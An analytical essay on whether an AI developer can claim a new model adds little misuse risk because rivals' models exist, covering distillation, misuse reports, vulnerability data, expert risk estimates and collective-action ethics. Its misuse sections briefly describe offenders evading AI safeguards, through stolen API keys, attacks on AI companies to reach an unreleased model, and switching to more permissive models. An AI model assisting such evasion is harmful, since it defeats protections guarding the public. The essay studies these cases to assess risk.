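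*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift for biological attacks depends on the model, the user's expertise, access to laboratories and DNA synthesis, and how well suppliers screen orders. The limits outside the model remain however many people download it, but they apply to the new model as much as the old one, so they lower the absolute risk of both and are not a reason for credit. They affect the credit only when the two models require different resources or expertise. If the older model needs a rack of servers and an expert to run it, and the new one runs on a laptop without expert help, the older one is a poor substitute even if it scores just as well.

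### Independence and distillation

The simplest failure of independence occurs when a developer cites a model that someone else built from the developer's own earlier weights. This is easy to spot if the modified model keeps the original's name.

*Distillation* is harder to detect. A company sends a stronger model many requests, collects its answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

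In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

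DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also made the three open-weight models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss. If those models had learned their biology from OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have been treating an ability that it had supplied itself as one already available elsewhere. The advisory doesn't establish this, because an accusation against a company doesn't show which of its models were trained on copied answers, or whose answers they were.

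Distillation might also help explain why a copied model can be weak at the tasks that matter for risk. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises it as a possible reason for K3's poor results on exploits. One plausible mechanism is that a guarded model refuses to write exploits, so it provides few examples to learn from, while it freely answers questions about mathematics and ordinary programming. If so, safeguards on closed models also reduce the risk from models distilled from them, and a rival's strong general scores are even less informative about its dangerous skills.

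A distilled model is as useful to an attacker as an independent one, so it belongs in the moving baseline. Independence matters more for forecasts. Suppose that rivals would need twelve months to match a new closed model by their own efforts but only five if they could train on its answers. Releasing the model would then give rivals the same ability seven months earlier, and an estimate of the release's risk should include that effect. The developer therefore should not cite the five-month gap as evidence that its release makes little difference.

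The developer assessing a new model often holds some of the best evidence of whether a rival's model was distilled from its own. It can search its records for accounts that sent requests in bulk, and report what it found when it cites the rival's model. It therefore doesn't have to presume that the rival's model is independent whenever nobody has proved otherwise, which is what the Commerce Department did in the 1980s with the origin of foreign machines' components.

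## Recorded misuse and expert estimates

Once a capability has spread, an assessor can look at what people have done with it. But a developer can argue that another model would add little risk whether the records show little misuse or a lot. It can argue that criminals have had capable models for years and little has happened, or that they are already misusing existing models heavily and so have what they need. Neither argument works unless the developer knows what the records leave out.

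### Who misuses models, and for what

AI companies can watch how people use the models they host, and some publish accounts of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. They used Claude to break into networks, run scams, monitor dissidents and write software for weapons. One app studio based in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks.

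Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

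Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so their sample probably overrepresents offenders who left a lot of evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in how its cases look, because they publicise its monitoring and support its complaints about rivals that copy its models.

### Guarded services or open weights?

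These reports can't show what share of offenders use open-weight models, because Anthropic sees only its own users. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no account to ban. Individual cases are more informative, because some show what people did to get access to a model with safeguards or what they did when it refused.

Many people who misused AI models went to a lot of trouble to get access. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid service. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. These people could have legally downloaded an open-weight model, which suggests that the available open-weight models were not a full substitute for the ones they sought.

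But an offender might prefer a stolen key even to running an equally good model on rented hardware. Anthropic points out that a stolen key also provides computing power at someone else's expense and makes the activity look like the key owner's.

Other offenders used several models. A military researcher in China ran one on an internal network alongside Claude. A platform for life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. This matches the availability argument's prediction that a user refused by one model will go to another. But Anthropic doesn't report how good the other model's answers were, so it is unclear whether users lost anything by switching.

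That platform appears in one of five biological cases in the September report. All five involved working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, not that Claude is about to enable an attack. In one case, Anthropic's filters confined a researcher to its weakest models, which the company thinks gave mostly clerical help. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases concern trained scientists with laboratories, so they provide little evidence about the novices described in most companies' thresholds.

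Misuse of an existing model shows that some people can get the model and think it worth using. Under the export-control test, this helps to establish that the model is available in fact, but not that it is comparable in quality to a new one. The people already misusing it might do more harm with a better model, and people who couldn't get past its safeguards might start misusing one with weaker safeguards. The group that attacked thirty companies to reach an unreleased model evidently thought it could use more help than it already had.

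### Software flaws found and exploited

Cybersecurity has unusually good records. People who find a software flaw can register it in a public catalogue, and several organizations list the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws registered that year. A separate tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

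If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of flaws while the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number they exploit roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400.

The recorded increase was smaller than that, because the share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of registered flaws grew by 45% (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). The share was 1.9% in the first half of 2025 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026).

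Other counts rose faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added 324 flaws to its official list of exploited flaws by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it counted for 2025. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google recorded 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month.

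VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws it first found to be exploited in a period by the number registered in the same period, but many of the exploited flaws are older. Attackers may not use a flaw until months or years after its publication, so nobody yet knows what share of 2026's flaws they will exploit. The figure can also change without any change in attackers' behaviour. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco expect discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. If discoveries then fell while attackers exploited as many flaws as before, the percentage would rise.

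The number of exploited flaws also does not equal the number of attacks. In early 2026 an AI agent run by a security company found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days. It still counts as one exploited flaw, the same as a flaw used once against a single victim.

Attackers who find a flaw themselves have no reason to register it, so it appears in neither the total nor the exploited count until somebody catches an attacker using it. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators who had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month, and the working exploits went into a private collection. Even known exploitation can be missing from an official list. VulnCheck saw attackers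 exploit 61 of its 495 flaws on decoy machines it runs, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that AI tools had helped find. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that AI's effect so far is real but modest and that the danger has been overhyped. The figures support the narrower claim that publicly reported flaws are no more likely to be exploited if AI helped find them. They don't measure how much AI helps attackers, who can use it to exploit a flaw that a person found or to find flaws they never report. They also go out of date quickly. The open-weight model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks came out in November, so data from the first half of the year can't show its effect.

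### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

None of these counts shows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The research organization SaferAI tries to estimate that difference. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied its method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they calculated

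expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They first used past data to estimate each factor for attackers who get no significant benefit from AI, then asked how that factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The factors are multiplied together, so modest changes compound. If AI raised all four by 20%, expected damage would slightly more than double (1.2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.07).

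Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer then drew random values from the ranges thousands of times and combined them to produce a spread of possible damage. For the other scenarios, language models simulated the experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The models often estimated much less uplift in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than the humans did, and they expressed more confidence.

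The AI of 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task raised it significantly further. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The count of seven in nine may also overstate how often AI raises the damage, because they left out scenarios in which they expected it to make a negligible difference.

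The baseline may also reflect some AI use. Much of the data came from the two or three years before the study, and by May 2024 GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks. If some attackers were benefiting from AI by then, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too low.

Murray and colleagues also assume that every attacker in a scenario has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight one. They therefore compare a world in which all attackers have such AI with one in which none do. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to compare it with the models attackers already have, and could use the same method to do so. Suppose a scenario's expected damage is $100 million without AI, $180 million with the best model attackers already have and $200 million with the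 new one. The new model adds $100 million against the fixed baseline of no AI, and $20 million against the moving baseline of existing models. The smaller figure is much less reliable, because an error of $20 million in either of the last two estimates could double it or reduce it to zero.

### Biological risk and quiet years

There are no such statistics for biological catastrophes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but for rare events that bound is very loose. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the usual 95% confidence level, three years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 63%, and ten years rule out only a risk above 26%, which is still higher than anyone was proposing.

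Experts estimate much smaller risks. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers kept such models proprietary and well guarded.

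Three years without such an epidemic would be 99.1% likely if the annual risk were 0.3%, and 95.6% likely if it were 1.5%. Three such years would therefore barely favour the lower figure, even though the higher one is five times as large. If the experts are wrong, experience will not soon show it. They had expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched it on the survey's chosen test in April 2025. That mistake was about timing and doesn't refute their estimate of the risk, but it is a reason to treat the estimate as tentative.

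### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation (Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*). Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he put at 30 million deaths. He thought open weights would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

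If each pandemic killed exactly 30 million people, 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 points. Greenblatt stresses that pandemic deaths have a long tail of very bad outcomes and that the number of competent bioterrorists is very uncertain. A gap of this size therefore isn't surprising, but it shows how rough the figure is. The survey's rise of 1.2 points would also give 100,000 expected deaths if the average epidemic it covers killed about 8 million people. The two sources could therefore imply the same expected death toll even if they differ on how often epidemics happen and how bad they are.

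A reader, Vasco Grilo, compared Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths with the toll of past epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year from 1900 to 2023. At that rate, epidemics would kill 2.36 million people in 2025, and Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4%. The addition looks small only because the total includes natural pandemics, which no AI developer causes or could prevent by withholding a model.

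Greenblatt's counterfactual is a world where both nobody releases such a model with open weights and closed models have high-quality safeguards against this misuse. He doubted the second condition held. He thought it quite plausible, perhaps 35% likely for o3 with good elicitation, that models already on sale without such safeguards could give this kind of help. If half the would-be attackers could get the same help from a poorly safeguarded closed model, an open-weight release would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 100,000. If an equally capable open-weight model were already out, a second would add far fewer, though the two together would still cause about 100,000.

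He nevertheless thinks that open-weight models at this level probably do more good than harm, because they help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Critics can dispute those benefits, but he doesn't use them to reduce the death toll he states. He would not, however, campaign for such releases himself.

### What each estimate compares

| Estimate | Situation without the AI | Situation with it | Result |
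|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers gain nothing significant from AI | All attackers have full access to it | More damage in 7 of 9 scenarios |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Risk as experts saw it before AI matched top virologists | AI matches them | 0.3% a year rises to 1.5% |
| Greenblatt | No open-weight models at this level, and closed ones well guarded | Such models have open weights | About 100,000 more deaths a year |

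All three estimate the effect of a whole class of AI systems, not the effect of adding one more model to those already released. A developer can't refute them by pointing out that a rival's model already has the capability, because the estimates include the rival's model.

The added risk in the survey depends heavily on the starting point. AI at the virologists' level adds 1.2 percentage points to the experts' original risk estimate, and 1.1 points to their estimate for a world with screening and guarded models. If attackers could already download an equally good model, the same figures would imply that another adds almost nothing. A developer would need an estimate for that last case to argue that its model adds little risk because the capability is already available, but the experts were not asked for one. A future survey could get it by asking about the same three conditions as a three-group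 trial.

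## What happens when many developers each point to the others

Even if every developer accurately measures the risk its own model adds and releases it only if that risk is small, the total risk can still become large. Many small additions can accumulate, or several models can each be enough to cause the harm, so that none of them adds any risk once another is available.

### Many small additions

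In an invented example, an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success. Ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises that chance by 1 percentage point over the best model then available. Every developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that adds 2 points or more.

| Release | Attacker's chance afterwards | Added to the best earlier option | Added to the starting point |
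|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2nd | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3rd | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10th | 11% | 1 point | 10 points |

If the baseline moves with each release, no release reaches the 2-point limit, even though the attacker's chance of success ends up eleven times as high. If the baseline is fixed at the start, the second release and every later one reach the limit.

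The ten one-point measurements are all correct, and they add up to the true increase of 10 points. The mistake is to compare each one with the limit without adding it to the earlier ones. The export rule against piecemeal decontrol guards against this by requiring officials to keep a running total.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover argued against ignoring small harms in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime and each eats one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they return, and each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but because nobody can notice the loss of one bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Bean Counting*, 2013).

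Glover concluded that when many acts add up to a harm, each act counts as a fraction of it, even if nobody can detect that fraction. He called this the *principle of divisibility*, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of his paper. Each bandit has taken a hundred beans, or one lunch, even if he stole them from many people. Small trials also miss small differences, so all ten developers in the example could honestly report that their model was not significantly more helpful than the one before.

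Glover also described a "size illusion", in which a donor correctly thinks that a gift won't end a famine but wrongly concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone. A developer would make the same error if it dismissed an added percentage point as negligible because the attacker's chance of success was already 10%. For the same number of attempts, one more point means as many extra successes as it would if the chance were 1%.

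### Two models that are each enough

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models. Either model alone would raise the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 6%, and having both would raise it no further.

| | B releases | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases** | 6% | 6% |
| **A withholds** | 6% | 1% |

If both developers release, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have left the chance at 6%. Each model adds nothing once the other is released, but together they raise the chance by 5 points. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined* because more than one cause was enough to produce it. A regulator who added up the two developers' figures would get zero and miss the increase.

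Both developers can claim zero added risk only if they release at the same time, or if each treats the other's release as certain. If A releases in March and B in June, A adds 5 points for three months, and only B can point to a model that was already out.

Glover considered someone who justifies taking a job in a chemical weapons laboratory by saying that somebody else would take it otherwise. He accepted that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference to what happens, but he thought that people often overlook an act's further effects. For example, a vote for a losing party can matter because a party that loses votes looks less worth supporting and so loses more. Similarly, releasing a second model that gives attackers nothing new could make a third developer more willing to release its own.

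He also discussed the worry that people who believed this principle would use it to excuse terrible behaviour. One answer is to let only a few people know about it. A company that publishes the principle in its safety policy can't do that, because its rivals can read the policy and adopt the same exception.

Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him.

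Parfit later withdrew this argument. In a draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), he held that an act harms someone, in the sense that matters morally, only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Neither gunman's shot left the victim worse off in this way, so neither man's act was wrong judged by its actual effects, although the two men together acted wrongly. This is the philosophical basis for a developer's reply that a release does no harm if it changes nothing.

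The reply is harder to use than it looks, because Parfit distinguished an act's actual effects from those a person had reason to expect. A gunman who doesn't know that the other will fire expects to kill, so he acts wrongly. Developers are usually in a similar position. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B would hold back, A's release adds 0.5 points in expectation, which is small but not zero. Parfit also considered gunmen who agree beforehand to shoot. Each acts wrongly in agreeing, because this makes the other more likely to fire. A developer that announces it will match any rival's release may likewise make that release more likely.

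Another of Parfit's examples helps distinguish the two kinds of case. Many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will take it to thirsty wounded men in the desert. While the cart has room, every pint gives each man a little more to drink. Once it is full, an extra pint only makes a pint overflow. A developer that claims its model makes no difference is claiming that the cart is full. In the example of the ten releases, the cart never fills, so each release adds some risk.

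*Overdetermination and Obligation* suggests that whether an act is wrong depends on the intentions of the people involved, and rejects the view that it depends directly on what the whole group's acts cause. Intentions may distinguish a murderer from a bystander, but they are less useful for judging AI developers, who seldom intend an attack.

These arguments don't change the estimate. If an equal model is certain to be available to the same attackers, a second one adds no risk, and an assessor should report that. But two correct reports of zero added risk don't show that the two releases were harmless together, so anyone with authority over both developers has to compare 6% with 1%.

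### Splitting the total

An assessor could avoid reporting zero twice by dividing the 5 points between the developers. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a general way to do this in 1953, now known as the *Shapley value*. The assessor takes every order in which the developers could have released their models, works out how much each developer adds in each order, and averages the results. Here there are two orders. A developer adds 5 points if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, so

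share of each developer = (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5 points

The shares always add up to the total increase, so they are useful for dividing costs such as compensation for victims, but they are a poor guide to whether a developer should release a model. If B is going to release anyway, A removes no risk by withholding its model, even though A's share is 2.5 points.

The shares also shrink as the number of developers grows, so a developer could lower its own share by counting more rivals. With three equal models, each developer's share is about 1.7 points, which is below the 2-point limit. All three would pass, even though the attacker's chance would still rise to 6%.

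Equal splitting errs in the opposite direction when a harm needs several contributions. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, describes two people who together save two lives, although neither could have saved anyone alone. It argues that each should count both lives, because without either person's act, nobody would have been saved. Similarly, if two AI models are useless to an attacker separately but add 4 points when used together, each developer's share is 2 points, yet withholding either model would prevent all 4. Parfit likewise rejected the "share-of-the-total" view in 1984 and argued for judging an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives.

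### When the alternative may not be real

A developer often doesn't know whether the model it points to can do what people claim, or whether attackers can get it. It should then weight the alternative by the probability that it is real. Suppose the attacker's chance is 1% with a search engine, 4% with the alternative and 5% with the new model, and call the probability that the alternative is real *p*. Then

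added risk = 5 − [4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)] = 4 − 3*p* points

If *p* is one half, the new model adds 2.5 points. To get below a 2-point limit, the developer would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the alternative was real. Treating a plausible rumour as a fact would reduce the figure to 1 point.

The true figure is either 1 or 4 points, and 2.5 is the average. This uncertainty matters more when many developers rely on the same alternative. If ten of them cite one rival model and it turns out to be much weaker than they inferred from its test scores, all ten will have underestimated their added risk.

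### "Someone will release it soon"

If a rival will catch up, that can shorten the period over which a release adds harm, but it doesn't remove the harm done before then. Suppose a new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%, attackers make 100 attempts a year, and a rival will publish an equal model in six months whatever the developer does. Releasing now leads to two extra successes on average over the 50 attempts made in those six months. After that, the rival's model would have given attackers the same help anyway.

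extra successes = increase in chance × attempts per year × years of lead

If the rival takes three years instead of six months, the release leads to 12 extra successes instead of 2. A developer that thinks the two times are equally likely should expect 7, the average. If it considers only the earlier date, it will expect 2. Forecasts of this kind have failed before, as the one about Itanium servers did in 2002.

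The relevant date is also the one on which the rival would release if the developer *held back*. Suppose the rival had planned to publish in a year but brings the date forward to six months from now because it expects competition from the developer. If the developer uses the earlier date, it will count two extra successes. But if withholding would have kept the rival to its original plan, the correct number is four.

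If two developers each justify releasing a model by predicting that the other will soon release a similar one, both predictions can be correct because each developer's plans lead the other to release. Correct predictions would therefore not show that restraint was pointless.

As with distillation, a release can also help rivals reach the next level of capability sooner. If it lets one of them publish an even more dangerous model three months earlier, the estimate should include the harm done in those three months.

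### The dispute over AI and cryptography

In December 2026, governments and companies were arguing over a case in which several developers had reached similar results. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

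While both companies keep their findings private, neither can use the other's as an excuse to publish, because attackers can't use a result they don't have access to. If both had published working attacks, each could have called its own paper redundant. The fact that two companies found the same thing is evidence that others could find it too, which is a weaker claim than that attackers already have it.

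People disagree about whether the companies should continue AI-powered cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cited unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). The sources added that the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a first look at any significant findings. VandeHei (2026) also reported the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

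The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers learn to trust a system by trying to break it, so fewer attempts would leave them with less reason for confidence. No one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar ones. But she supported careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, especially when people need time to repair them. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which she disclosed.

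Her argument starts from the same premise as "someone else will" but leads to a different action. If adversaries will eventually find a weakness, defenders gain by finding it first, though they gain nothing by making a working attack public before they have replaced the weak system. A developer that expects rivals to match its model can use the same premise to justify early testing and warnings, but not an early release.

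This argument doesn't settle the problem that a discovery can itself help a rival. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, VandeHei reported, and China couldn't steal an attack that nobody had worked out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, made the same point but noted that a thief could take the models themselves and have them do the work. He estimated that a pause gains between a few months and a year or two. During that time, defenders don't learn what will break or when, and models keep improving, so attacks could come quickly once somebody resumed the research.

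The value of pausing or keeping a discovery secret depends on how far behind other developers are. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz thought that Chinese developers would need about 12 months to make such discoveries. Suppose that defenders need six months to replace a weak system. Publishing an attack today would leave the system exposed for all six months. Withholding it would reduce the exposure to three months if a rival would find the attack in three months, and to none if the rival would need a year. This assumes that defenders would replace the system just as fast without seeing the attack.

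Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, which gives them roughly six months. Organizations that take longer would remain exposed after a rival's discovery, even if the two companies kept their secret.

### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies could stop developers from excusing one another. Here is how each would work in the two examples above, if the cap on total risk were set at a 5% chance of success:

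| Remedy | Ten small additions | Two equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Safeguards from the second release onwards | Safeguards on both |
| Cap on total risk | No unguarded release after the fourth | No unguarded release of either |
| Expiry dates for findings | No effect | Helps only if an expected release fails to appear |
| Joint commitment | Works if all ten take part | Works if both take part |

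A *fixed baseline* is the easiest to adopt, because a company can use it alone, without testing its rivals' models. The burden falls mostly on latecomers. In the first example, the tenth developer is held responsible for an increase of 10 points, but perfect safeguards on its model would lower the attacker's chance only from 11% to 10%. With two equal models, safeguards on one would not lower the attacker's chance at all if the other were unguarded.

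The objection that restraint by one developer may protect nobody is sometimes correct. Parfit conceded that a person who holds back alone may bear a "pointless cost" when others are certain to go ahead. If developer B's model is already public and the same attackers can use it, developer A would lose customers by withholding its own model and make nobody safer.

The objection is much weaker before B has released anything. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B would hold back if A did, so that A's restraint lowers the attacker's expected chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. With 100 attempts a year, that prevents an average of one successful attack every two years. If a successful attack does $100 million of damage, A's restraint is worth $50 million a year to the public. A might still lose more than that by holding back, but it would have to argue this openly instead of assuming the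 benefit was zero.

A *cap on total risk* also covers combinations that a fixed baseline can miss when developers assess one model at a time. Suppose two models would each raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2.5% alone, but to 7% together. Each adds 1.5 points to the fixed baseline, so both fall within a 2-point limit. A 5% cap would block the second model because its release would bring the total to 7%.

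However, a cap requires someone to estimate the total risk, and absolute risks are much harder to estimate than differences. Someone must also decide how to divide the risk allowed under the cap. If it goes to whoever releases first, developers have a reason to hurry. In the first example, four companies would use all of it, and the fifth would face a restriction that the other four had avoided. And if a developer outside the scheme publishes weights that raise the total to 8%, nobody can bring it back down. The regulator must then either keep restricting developers whose restraint may achieve little, or raise the cap and let developers start adding risk again.

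*Expiry dates* on findings guard against forecasts that prove wrong and evidence that goes out of date. A company might relax the filters on a model it hosts because it expects a rival to release an open-weight model in March. If the finding expires at the end of March, the company must then show that the rival's model is out or restore its filters. The drawbacks are that the company must retest every few months and customers may lose access they depend on. For an open-weight model, an expiry date is useful only if it falls before release.

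Expiry dates on findings don't stop small additions to risk from building up. They can make the buildup worse, because each time a developer renews a finding against a moving baseline, it brings the newest models into the comparison. Expiry dates therefore work best with a fixed baseline or cap.

With two equal models, the attacker's chance can fall from 6% back to 1% only if both developers act. They can do this without waiting for a regulator by making a *joint commitment*. This is the reverse of Parfit's case of the gunmen who agree to shoot, because each developer's promise makes the other more likely to hold back. A company that uses the collective-action defence has a particular reason to seek such a commitment, because it would solve the problem the company cites.

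If each developer promises to hold back only while the others do, each runs less risk of being the only one to lose out by holding back. But this also makes the arrangement fragile, because a mistaken belief that one developer has broken the promise could release all the others from it. Developers therefore need a way to check on one another.

The other difficulty is that outsiders may release what the members of a commitment hold back. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian raised this objection to the NSA's proposed restrictions. In the Reuters story, he predicted that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. But a commitment can be useful even if it only works for a while. The members' restraint achieves nothing at a given level of capability if an outsider already offers an equal model, but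 if the outsider is six months behind, the members can give defenders six months to prepare.
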